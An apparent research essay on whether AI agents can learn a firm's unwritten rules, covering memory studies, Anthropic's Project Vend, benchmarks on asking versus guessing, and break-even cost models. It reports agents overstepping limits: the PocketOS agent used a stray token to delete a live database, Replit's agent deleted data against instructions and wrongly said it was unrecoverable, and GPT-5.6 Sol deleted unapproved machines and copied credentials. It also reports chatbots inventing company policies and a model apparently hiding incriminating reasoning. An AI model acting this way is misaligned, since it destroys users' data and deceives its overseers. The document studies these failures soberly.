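For example, the agent learned a skill stating the backup rule from its experience on day 2. When it had to update a project file on day 19, it made the backup first and passed. The plain model overwrote the file and failed.

Over the 30-day series, skills raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 41.1% to 44.0% and Kimi K2.5's from 21.4% to 28.3%. Training Kimi's weights as well raised its accuracy to 40.6%. The share of file jobs that Kimi completed without a mistake stayed at 2.0% with skills alone and rose to 16.5% with training. In the 14-day series, where the house rules were the main difficulty, skills alone raised that share from 18.2% to 33.8%, and adding training raised it to 51.9%. Written rules evidently helped, but Kimi needed training to follow several of them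 reliably at once. In one job, it had a skill about the time format but still left out another required field.

Xia and colleagues made the tasks harder over the 30 days, so every version's accuracy fell, and the benefit of learning showed only in comparison with the plain model. That benefit was largest between about day 11 and day 22, and in the last week all versions did about equally badly. Knowing a firm's rules helps an agent little when the task itself is too hard for it. Kimi with everything it had learned also ended slightly below GPT-5.2 with no memory, so a firm could have got about as much improvement by switching to a better model.

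These tests are designed to reward learning. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) instead used ordinary tasks, which an agent can do without having done the others, and ran them one after another in a single session. A session had up to 40 repairs to the same software project or up to 20 errands on the same simulated phone. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded about as often as when they started afresh on each task, while DeepSeek v4 Pro's success rate was 5.9 percentage points lower. All three wrote 20–60% less text, and in the software projects they opened 24–32% fewer files because they were already familiar with the project.

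For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, experience saved effort without improving the results. That is still a useful kind of learning, like a clerk getting faster without becoming more accurate. It may not lower the cost, though, because the model has to process a longer history at each step.

Froger and colleagues also trained a smaller model inside long sessions and rewarded it for later tasks as well as the current one. This resembles the proposal to train models to write notes that help the next copy. On software repairs, which its training had not covered, the model did 6.0 points worse in one long session than when it started each repair afresh. By the same comparison, a version trained on separate tasks did 21.9 points worse. Training can evidently help a model cope with its own history, but here it did not eliminate the disadvantage.

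### Notes that make later work worse

Like Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 has done worse with its own notes than without them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 19 puzzles that it could solve without notes. The model updated its notes after each puzzle, with access to the correct solution. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19, so the repeated rewriting caused the decline.

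Zhang and colleagues found that the rewriting merged lessons that did not belong together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In the clerk's office, "the courier's invoices carry no purchase order" might become "regular small invoices need no purchase order", and the agent would then pay a fraudster who sent a small invoice every month.

They also let newer models manage their own notes over 400 steps:

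| Model | Accuracy without notes | Best accuracy with notes | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined, and only Sonnet 5 ended up better than it had been without notes. Agents that kept the raw records of past cases usually did at least as well as agents that summarised them. A firm could therefore have its agents keep the raw records, at least until there are too many to read.

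Rewriting skills is particularly bad for local knowledge, which a model cannot have learned in training. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents that rewrite their own skills without outside feedback tend to delete what the model did not already know and rarely put it back. Marking the passages that contain this knowledge and asking the agent to pay attention to them, with the text otherwise unchanged, raised pass rates by an average of 4.8 points.

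Agents also write poor skills for tasks they have not yet tried. In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills that agents wrote in advance lowered their scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with having no skills, while skills curated by people raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *FinSkillBench* (2026) found that self-written skills usually did not improve a single attempt at an investment task. It did not test whether they would help if the agent could correct them over many attempts.

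Even a correct note can do harm once the firm changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) let agents complete a task in a simulated calendar, task list or mail program, then changed one detail without announcing it, such as renaming a calendar's "attendees" field to "guests" or changing the highest priority from 1 to 4. Where the documentation did not explain the detail, agents with no experience got the next task right 63% of the time, and agents with up-to-date experience always did. Agents with out-of-date experience succeeded 23% of the time, because they repeated what had worked before.

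Memory files and skills caused a milder form of the same problem as an ongoing conversation. More practice reduced success after a change, from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten in one set of tests. Telling the agents about the update barely helped. Instructing them to check the stored result after each action raised success from 23% to 69%, but took more than three times as many model calls. Most of the six models were small and cheap, and one of them, Qwen3.8-Flash, checked its work unprompted and nearly always recovered. The failure therefore seems avoidable with better models or harnesses.

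Catrinescu assumes that 3% of the work an AI covers goes out of date each year. In that model, the firm only loses the use of the old knowledge. The calendar tests suggest that an agent may keep using it, which would leave the firm worse off than if the agent had never learned it.

### Project Vend

The best-documented attempt to keep an agent in one job outside the laboratory is a small shop that Anthropic ran in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. In the first phase, in 2025, an agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

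In an Anthropic experiment, an AI agent ran a shop and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. Customers repeatedly talked it into discounts. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic concluded that the agent "did not reliably learn from these mistakes". The agent had the local knowledge because an employee had told it, but it did not act on that knowledge for long.

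By the second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes, the shop had expanded to New York and London, and weeks in which it lost money had become rare. Several things had changed:

- **The model.** Anthropic moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5.
- **Tools.** The agent got customer records, a better way to research prices, and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item.
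- **Procedures.** Anthropic's staff made the agent check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. They had noticed that it tended to blurt out a low price and an optimistic date.
- **A manager.** A second agent, Seymour Cash, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

Anthropic counts the procedures among the most effective changes and compares them to institutional memory. The AI manager helped little. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. Anthropic notes that the manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots.

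The procedures improved the shop because Anthropic's staff had studied its mistakes and written rules to prevent them. The staff did that part of the learning, and the agent followed the rules. It is unknown how much the better models contributed, because the changes overlapped and the customers had also begun to tire of haggling. To separate the effects, Anthropic would have had to run the old model with the new procedures and the new model without them.

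The agent was still easy to persuade. When Anthropic handed it to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Andon Labs has since opened an AI-run store in San Francisco. In September 2026, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report by the local news site SFGATE that the store had no customers and was losing money fast. Many shops run by people also fail, so this is weak evidence about the agent.

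### An agent and a human newcomer in the same job

All of these studies compare agents with other agents or with their own earlier results. None follows an agent and a newly hired person through the same job over the same months, although an employer has to make that comparison.

A large company with many similar accounts offices could run one. It would assign each office at random to take on an experienced clerk from another firm, an agent that keeps its notes, or the same agent with its notes wiped every night. All three would have the same access to files and could ask colleagues the same questions. The company would track the share of invoices that each handled correctly, what the mistakes cost, and how many minutes colleagues spent helping. The trial should last at least eight months, since that is roughly how long Danish managers said an experienced hire needs. The results might look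 like this:

| Invoices handled correctly | Month 1 | Month 3 | Month 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New clerk | 92% | 95% | 99% |
| Agent that keeps its notes | 90% | 96% | 96% |
| Agent with its notes wiped | 90% | 90% | 91% |

In these invented figures, the agent quickly learns what it can write down and then stops improving, while the clerk overtakes it. Patel's argument implies a pattern like this. If reading and note-taking are enough, the agent should also reach 99%, and sooner than the clerk. A company that stopped the trial after three months could not tell which view was right.

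Coworkers might answer the clerk's questions more willingly than the agent's, as the experiment by Song and colleagues suggests. The company would therefore need to record which questions went unanswered, so that it did not mistake a lack of help for an inability to learn. The supplier could also release a better model during the eight months. To measure how much of the improvement came from the new model, the company could switch the agents in some offices to it, keep the others on the old one, and compare the two groups.

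## What agents do when they lack local knowledge

An agent new to a firm will sometimes need a fact that is not in the files and that no colleague has mentioned. It can ask, stop or guess. A wrong guess can be a statement, such as telling a customer about a rule the firm does not have, or an action, such as a payment or deletion based on a mistaken assumption about how the firm works.

### Rules that nobody made

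In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline gave no such refunds after travel, and it refused his claim. It argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said, but in February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered it to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

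The chatbot's reply linked to the page with the correct rule, so the local knowledge was already written down, but the chatbot contradicted it.

In April 2025, Cursor's AI support agent invented a policy on a question that no company page covered. Users had found that opening the code editor on one computer logged them out on another. The agent, which signed its emails "Sam", replied that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. The company traced the logouts to a change in its login security, and a co-founder apologised, but some users had already said they were cancelling.

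Many software companies limit the number of devices, so Sam's reply would have fairly described some other firm's policy. A model with a lot of general knowledge and little local knowledge can easily produce such an answer. A new support employee might have made the same guess, but she would have known that nobody had told her about the policy.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Most of what is known about its accident comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post its founder, Jer Crane, wrote about 30 hours afterwards.

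On 24 April 2026, Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Its login details did not match what the system expected. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It searched for a token (a password for programs) that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single command, and the volume was gone nine seconds later. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the newest backup stored elsewhere was three months old.

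The next morning, customers arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the offices rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Several facts about the company would have stopped a careful worker, and Crane himself did not know all of them:

| Fact | Did Crane know it? |
|---|---|
| The volume held the live database | Presumably |
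| Crane had created the token only to manage web domains | Yes |
| The token could also delete storage | No |
| Railway kept the backups inside the volume itself | He does not say, but he calls the fact buried in Railway's documentation |
| Railway's programming interface deleted data at once, while its dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion | He does not mention the 48 hours |

A newly hired engineer would also have lacked most of these facts, but she could have avoided the accident by asking Crane before deleting anything. He knew that nobody wanted a volume deleted, even though he did not know what the token could do. Asking can therefore work even when the person who answers lacks some of the same facts.

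The agent also had written rules. When Crane asked it to explain the deletion, it quoted an instruction in capital letters never to guess, and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. It also quoted a rule against destructive commands unless the user asks for them. As quoted, that rule covers commands in git, the program that tracks changes to code, so it did not strictly apply to storage. The instruction against guessing did apply but did not prevent the deletion.

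The agent's answer, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted. When a model explains an earlier choice, it writes new text from the record of the session, and it can produce a plausible reason that had no influence on the choice. Crane is also the only source for the explanation and the rules, and he was angry with two suppliers when he published them.

On Railway's blog, Abdelwahab confirmed the main events, including that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and used it on an old route that deleted data immediately. He also reported that Railway had since recovered all of PocketOS's data. Press reports that closely followed Crane's post, such as Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), had predicted weeks of reconstruction, but the harm was a few days of disruption.

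### Other wrong guesses

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent had the relevant local knowledge and ignored it. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a purer case of missing knowledge inside OpenAI. A user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers on a shared server). When the model could not find those names where it looked, it picked three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work. In another case, a job could not read its files, so the model searched hidden folders for login details and copied them to another machine. The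 user had asked it to keep the job running but had not asked it to move login details.

As with PocketOS, the model met an obstacle and looked for a way round it when it should have reported it. In October 2026, Anthropic described similar behaviour in a review of unintended actions its models had taken during tests and internal use. OpenAI says that such behaviour comes partly from "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". That assumption will often be wrong in an office, where many rules are unwritten.

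### How often agents ask

Press reports of accidents cannot show how often agents guess, because they cover the cases that went badly. Researchers have measured this by removing parts of complete instructions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did so with 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder or writing a sales report. Each task had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the rules were vague or missing. The researchers ran every version three times with each combination of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

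With complete instructions, agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs and finished it without breaking a rule in 76.5%. The other versions gave these results:

| Gap in the instructions | Agent asked a question | Agent finished the task | Agent finished it and kept every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal vague | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context vague | 11.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% |
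| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Rules vague | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Agents asked questions most often when they did not know what the user wanted, and least often when nobody had told them a rule. An agent notices a missing goal because it cannot start without one, but it can finish a task without noticing that it lacks a rule. In the invented clerk's office, an agent told to "prepare the report" might well ask which report, but an agent told to move the payment run to Friday would have no reason to ask whether the day mattered.

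The zero in the last row exaggerates the danger, because Huang and colleagues gave the agents tools whose use broke the hidden rules, such as access to secret files. Most unwritten rules in an office are harder to break by accident. When the instructions stated the rules, agents followed them in 98.7% of runs, so a firm that knows its rules and writes them down can prevent most violations of this kind.

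The user never replied to the agents' questions. To estimate how much replies would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run in which an agent had asked a question with the same agent's average result under complete instructions. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the rules were missing, because so few agents had asked.

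Agents also used about 62% more tokens when context was missing than when they had complete instructions, probably because they were searching for the right file and comparing candidates.

### Guessing which thing the user meant

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied requests closer to the one at PocketOS. They built 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old copy of some code or restarting a service, from real incidents and software documentation. They varied how clearly the request stated the action, how precisely it named the object, and how much damage a mistake could do. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had touched the wrong object or done more than necessary. The agents worked without human approval.

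Depending on the model and harness, agents overstepped in 27.0–46.3% of runs. If runs in which the agent took no action are left out, the range is 55.8–67.8%. Naming the object precisely mattered most. When the request did so, agents acted in 70.9% of runs and 67.9% of those actions were safe. When it said something like "the old one" and several objects fitted, they still acted in 59.5% of runs, but only 8.6% of the actions were safe. The share of all runs in which agents overstepped therefore rose from

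0.709 × (1 − 0.679) ≈ 23%

to

0.595 × (1 − 0.086) ≈ 54%

An agent could reasonably accept more risk of being wrong when little is at stake, so it should act less often when a mistake would spread. The agents hardly adjusted for this, acting in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would affect a shared or live system.

Models differed widely in how often they asked. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 38.3% or 44.5%, depending on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing what it would do. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness gives the model a more obvious way to ask. Huang and colleagues also found that the harness matters. When instructions were incomplete, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of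 runs, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three harnesses.

An agent's performance also depends on how well users can say what they want. In *SWE-Journey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), coding assistants worked for simulated users with different backgrounds over long conversations. The assistants passed more than 75% of the tests of requested features when the user was a software architect, and fewer than 25% when the user could not code. Every newcomer to a firm is in a position similar to that of the assistants working for non-coders, because the people giving instructions leave out unwritten practices they no longer notice.

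### Whether newer models guess less

These studies tested different models on different tasks, so their figures cannot show a trend. OpenAI has compared its own successive models, and the trend changed direction during 2026. It replayed its staff's coding sessions with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI suspects that greater persistence was part of the cause, since a model that keeps trying after a setback has more chances to do something unwanted.

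OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. In a separate test, OpenAI gave models a task that was difficult or impossible within their permitted scope. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without the released product's safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

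The improvement is real but probably smaller than the fall from 48% to zero suggests. OpenAI designed that test around a failure it already knew about, and the broader simulation showed only a halving. OpenAI also relied on the model's written reasoning to identify misbehaviour when it assessed GPT-5.6, and it says GPT-6 Astra is less likely to put incriminating information there. If it used the same method for the newer model, some of the drop in flags could reflect misbehaviour becoming harder to detect. The tests also don't measure whether a model asks about an ordinary house rule, which is harder than obeying a stated limit because the model has to notice that nobody has stated one.

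### How human newcomers compare

People also make mistakes when they are new. Researchers at the Institute for Work & Health in Toronto found from compensation claims in Ontario that workers in their first month in a job were more than three times as likely to have an injury that kept them off work as workers who had been in the job for over a year. Dangerous jobs tend to have more newcomers, which may explain some of the gap. But not knowing local hazards, such as which machine starts without warning, is a likely cause of the rest. Even newcomers whose output is close to normal, like the experienced hires in the Danish survey, may therefore be far more likely to have an accident than established workers.

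Speed is one of several ways an agent's mistakes differ from a new worker's. A person at PocketOS could also have deleted the volume with one command, but she would have needed time to find a token and work out how to use it. Meanwhile, she might have had second thoughts or mentioned the plan to a colleague.

Agents and new employees also differ in their access. Firms seldom let a new engineer delete the live database in her first week, and they widen her access as they come to trust her. The PocketOS agent could use any key that somebody had left in a file it could read, so it had roughly the founder's access but little local knowledge.

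Copies of an agent also tend to make the same mistake. Suppose 50 accounts offices each hire a new clerk, and each clerk has a 2% chance of paying a certain kind of fraudulent invoice in the first month. On average, one office loses money. If the clerks err independently, the chance that five or more offices lose money is about one in 300. If the offices use 50 copies of one agent that all read the invoice the same way, the average loss is the same, but there is a 2% chance that all 50 offices pay. But one correction can fix all 50 copies, whereas each clerk would have to be told.

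The most important difference between a new employee and a model may be that the employee knows she is new. A clerk in her first week expects the office to have rules that nobody has told her, so she may ask about them before she changes the payment run. Models also know that offices have such rules, but the figures for missing rules suggest that they seldom act on this knowledge.

### What it takes to make an agent ask

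The simplest remedy is to instruct the agent to ask, and instructions do affect how often it asks. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when its instructions described the user as sitting beside it and waiting to help, and 124 when they described the user as a busy executive who should not be disturbed.

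But the instruction against guessing did not prevent the deletion at PocketOS, and models can also overdo it. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore trained a model to ask, with a reward for each question equal to

log P(right answer, given the user's reply) − log P(right answer, without it)

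where a separate, unchanging model supplies the probabilities. If a reply raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. A reply that changes nothing earns nothing. A further reward or penalty depends on whether the model was right to ask at all.

Agents can be trained to ask about vague instructions. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions in one test and chose correctly between asking and answering in 84% of all cases. Such training needs examples where someone already knows whether the instruction was incomplete. A firm would have to create these examples for its own unwritten rules, but if it could list those rules, it could give the agent the list instead.

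*CONTRA* (2026) describes a different way for coding agents to choose questions. The agent writes programs for each possible answer to a question, runs them, and asks the user only if the programs behave differently. An accounts agent could do something similar. If it would pay a courier invoice regardless of which department ordered the delivery, it doesn't need to ask which one did. But an agent can only test questions it thinks of, and the agent at PocketOS seems never to have considered whether the volume also served the live system.

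### What asking costs

A question is worth asking when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the agent's guess is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of the question. If a colleague produces $25 an hour and spends three minutes on an answer, c is $1.25. An agent that is 95% sure how to code a courier invoice, where a mistake costs $20 to correct, should not ask, because the expected loss is only $1. An agent that is 99% sure that a volume holds only test data should ask, since 1% of a $100,000 loss is $1,000.

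The agent estimating p is the same one that lacks the local knowledge. By its own account, the PocketOS agent assumed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, so in effect it set p near zero. A safer rule for such an agent is to ignore p and ask before acting whenever L is large and the action is hard to undo. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested did not follow this rule, since raising the possible damage barely changed how often they acted.

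Pu and colleagues found that questions become less valuable as an agent asks more of them. Sonnet 4.5 asked the busy executive 124 questions, which raised its average score by 16.7 points. When its instructions described a user who had other work but was available, it asked 117 more and gained another 7.1 points, so each extra question added less than half as much, on average, as the earlier ones.

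At that higher rate, 241 questions in 300 attempts, an agent handling 100 invoices a day would ask about 80 questions and take up four hours of its colleagues' time. But Pu and colleagues had removed information from every task. If only one invoice in ten had a gap, the same agent would ask about eight questions and take up 24 minutes of its colleagues' time, worth $10. The cost depends mostly on whether the agent can tell which invoices have gaps, and it affects whether replacing the clerk saves money.

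AI companies also want agents to avoid needless questions. OpenAI, for example, monitors whether agents ask for confirmation when the task is already clear and no policy requires it.

### Limiting what a wrong guess can do

A firm that expects its agents to guess can also limit the harm those guesses do. If Railway had let Crane restrict his token to web domains, the agent could not have used it to delete anything. Crane wants suppliers to offer such limits on every token, and says users had asked Railway for them for years.

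To set narrow permissions, somebody has to know what the job requires and what each permission allows. Crane did not know what his own token allowed, though he had made it himself. Narrow permissions also do little when the job itself needs a powerful tool. Ji and colleagues found that agents did more than necessary in 14–38% of runs when the task changed a single object, such as a file or a software package. The figure was 59.8% for tasks involving traffic between servers and 77.2% for those involving shared capacity or monitoring, because one setting there affects many other things. The clerk's payment run is such a setting. An agent that runs payments needs permission to schedule them, and the same permission lets it move the run to Friday.

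Another safeguard is to require a person's approval for each action. But Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of such requests. Those requests may all deserve approval, but people who see a long series of harmless ones may stop reading them. Approval is more useful if the firm requires it only for the few irreversible actions. It also has to come through a channel that the agent cannot use, such as a text message to a manager. A box asking the user to type the volume's name would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, which already had the volume's identifier.

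Making actions reversible is the only remedy here that works when neither the agent nor its supervisor has seen the risk. After the accident, Railway changed its programming interface so that every deletion takes effect only after 48 hours. The dashboard already had this delay, and Tom's Hardware noted that the change closed the path that had let the agent bypass it. A safeguard of this kind therefore has to cover every route to the same action. The supplier has to store the data for two more days, but nobody has to predict which deletion will be a mistake.

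The delay helps only if somebody notices in time. Crane noticed a missing database almost at once, but an accounts office might not discover a duplicate payment for months, and it cannot get back money that has gone to a fraudster. The equivalent safeguard for payments is to hold unusual ones for a day or two, which annoys some suppliers but gives a person time to review them.

The payment run falls between these cases. If an agent moved it to Friday, the treasury team would not get its Thursday night report and would complain on Friday morning. The office could move the run back within a minute and then write down why the day matters, but it could not recover that night's report.

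## How fast agents can replace workers, given this evidence

Before an agent can take over a clerk's job, it has to learn enough about the firm. The Danish managers estimated that a person who already knows the trade needs about eight months to do this, but an agent could need far less time or far more.

Suppose the eight months consist of two months of reading, two of asking colleagues and four of waiting for events such as a quarter-end or a supplier's complaint. An agent could do the reading in an afternoon. Copies of the agent could also pool their experience. A clerk who handles 100 invoices a day would see a problem that affects one in 10,000 about once every five months. Fifty copies, each handling 100 a day in offices with the same rules, would see it every other day, and the first to solve it could leave a note for the others.

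Waiting is harder to shorten, because feedback arrives at the pace of the business. Suppose an agent doesn't know an office rule and makes two wrong payments each working day. If the supplier's statement reveals the mistake after 60 days, the agent will have made 86 wrong payments by then, and fifty copies will have made 4,300. Colleagues may also tell an agent less than they would tell a new clerk. Nearly a quarter of the professionals whom Song and colleagues asked to share their expertise with AI systems refused, and agents miss the conversations over lunch where a clerk might learn about the deputy's moods. An agent that cannot get answers, or cannot turn what it sees into better judgement, might never reach the clerk's standard.

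### A break-even model

An agent that knows enough will still replace a worker only if this saves the firm money. According to the model in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026), a firm should move a task to an agent when the agent's full cost is lower than the person's. The agent's cost includes running it, a share of what the firm spent developing it, and an allowance for errors, broken rules and a damaged reputation. The person's cost includes an allowance for mistakes, absence and quitting.

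A simpler version has two steps:

yearly saving per post = W − R − S − E

payback time = F ÷ (N × yearly saving per post)

W is the wage the firm no longer pays, R is the cost of running the agent, and S is the cost of supervising it. E is the expected loss from wrong guesses that the worker would not have made. F is the cost of setting the agent up, and N is the number of posts that share this cost. The figures in the next two examples are invented.

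The first job is on a support desk where 100 people answer questions about the same software, and a newcomer learns the work in three months. Each person earns $40,000 and handles 12,000 chats a year. The agent costs 50 cents a chat, or $6,000 a year per post. A supervisor on $60,000 checks the work of ten posts, which adds another $6,000. In 2% of chats the agent gives a bad answer that a person would have avoided, at an average cost of $20, so the expected loss is $4,800. The firm saves $23,200 a year per post. If it costs $1 million to connect the agent to the company's systems, prepare the recorded chats and test the result, the payback time is

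$1,000,000 ÷ (100 × $23,200) ≈ 0.43 years

or about five months.

The second job is that of a factory's production scheduler. She is the only person who knows which customers will accept a late order and which machine spoils the next batch after a change of colour, and it took her four years to learn this. She earns $90,000 a year. The agent costs $10,000 a year to run, and the engineer's time spent checking its plans costs another $20,000. It makes 1,000 decisions a year and again gets 2% of them wrong where she would not have, but in this job a mistake costs $2,000 on average, so the expected loss is $40,000. The firm therefore saves $20,000 a year. Setup costs $200,000, much of it for her time, and the firm can't spread this over other posts, so it takes ten years to recover. If knowledge goes out of date at the 3% a year that Catrinescu assumes, about a quarter of what the agent had learned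 would be out of date by then.

The table shows how the payback time changes when one input halves or doubles.

| Input | Support desk, halved | Support desk, doubled | Scheduler, halved | Scheduler, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.2 months | 5.2 months | 10 years | 10 years |
| Running cost | 4.6 months | 7.0 months | 8 years | 20 years |
| Supervision | 4.6 months | 7.0 months | 6.7 years | never |
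| Losses from wrong guesses | 4.7 months | 6.5 months | 5 years | never |
| Setup cost | 2.6 months | 10.3 months | 5 years | 20 years |
| Posts that share the setup cost | 10.3 months | 2.6 months | – | 5 years |

None of these changes delays the support desk's payback beyond a year. But the number of posts can differ between firms by much more than a factor of two, and a small company with one support worker would take 43 years to recover the same setup cost. The number of posts is therefore the most important input when comparing jobs.

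The most important input for the scheduler is the loss from wrong guesses. If the agent erred in 4% of decisions instead of 2%, the firm would lose money every year, however little the setup had cost. Cheaper models would help much less, since the payback time would be 6.7 years even if the agent cost nothing to run.

A firm can usually reduce errors by spending more on setup, but each improvement tends to cost more than the last. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that firms will therefore often do best to automate part of a task and leave the rest to a person. Suppose 800 of the scheduler's decisions are routine, with mistakes that cost $250, and 200 are hard, with mistakes that cost $9,000. The hard ones account for $36,000 of the $40,000 loss. If she kept the hard decisions and the agent took the rest, that might free 60% of her time,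 worth $54,000. After subtracting $8,000 for running the agent, $6,000 for checking it and $4,000 for its mistakes, the firm would gain $36,000 a year. A setup cost of $100,000 would then pay back in under three years. But the factory has only one scheduler, so it gains the $54,000 only if she goes part-time or has other useful work to do.

Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 tasks that computer vision could help with, such as visual inspection. If each firm paid for its own system, the tasks worth automating accounted for only about 11% of the pay for all these tasks. The share rose substantially when one supplier spread the cost over every firm with the same task. Language models start out more capable than the vision systems in the study, so setup may now be cheaper. But spreading the cost does little for the scheduler's factory, because no other firm would pay for what she knows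 about her machines.

In models of this kind, firms keep their workers as agents improve, and switch only when an agent costs less than a worker. All 100 posts on the support desk would reach that point together, so in jobs with many identical posts, replacement could look slow for years and then happen quickly.

### Why single departures are a poor guide to replacing a team

The break-even model assumes that replacing the hundredth worker costs the same as replacing the first. The studies of workers' deaths can't support that assumption, because in nearly every case most of the dead worker's colleagues stayed.

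Suppose an office of ten clerks depends on 1,000 unwritten facts, and each clerk knows 40% of them, independently of the others. When some clerks leave, the office loses the facts that they knew and none of the remaining clerks do. If k clerks leave, the number lost is

1,000 × (1 − 0.6ᵏ) × 0.6¹⁰⁻ᵏ

| Clerks who leave | Facts the office loses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 5 | 72 |
| 8 | 354 |
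| 9 | 594 |
| 10 | 994 |

Multiplying the loss from one departure by ten gives an estimate of 40 facts lost when all ten clerks leave, but the true loss is 994. A company that replaced its clerks one at a time would see almost no trouble from the first five replacements. It might conclude that the agents had learned what the clerks knew, when the remaining five clerks were answering the agents' questions.

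In a real office, what one clerk knows is not independent of what the others know. If each clerk looks after different suppliers, the first departure does more damage than calculated and the last does less. The calculation also assumes that the agents learn nothing. If they write down every answer, the office loses fewer facts, so a firm has good reason to replace a team gradually and to check what the agents have recorded before the next clerk leaves.

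Supervision also becomes harder as people leave, because whoever checks the agents has to know enough to spot a wrong guess. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats the loss of human skill through automation as something a firm controls by choosing which workers to keep engaged. In the office of ten, keeping two clerks would preserve 640 of the 994 facts. Replacing the hypothetical clerk in the earlier example saved $30,000 a year, so by keeping two the firm would forgo $60,000 a year in savings.

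Mistakes are also easier to reverse when some of the team remains to teach new hires. A firm that regrets replacing all ten clerks can hire people who know accounting, but nobody is left to teach them how the office works.

### Changing the work so that it needs less local knowledge

A firm can also change the work itself. In the clerk's office, the software could produce the treasury team's report whenever the payment run finishes, and then nobody would need to know about Thursday. The firm could also give the courier company one purchase order for the whole year and make suppliers use a website that rejects duplicate invoices. Much of what the clerk knows would then have no use, so an agent would not need to learn it.

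Somebody still has to find out what the clerk knows before the firm can redesign the process to work without that knowledge. A consultant who didn't know about the treasury report would just move the payment run. But the firm needs her knowledge only once, for the redesign, and afterwards has no notes to keep up to date.

Exceptions often exist for good reasons, though. The late invoice in Suchman's study would have failed any automatic check because its purchase order was missing, and the supplier would have gone unpaid. A supplier that refuses to use the website may be the only one that makes a certain part.

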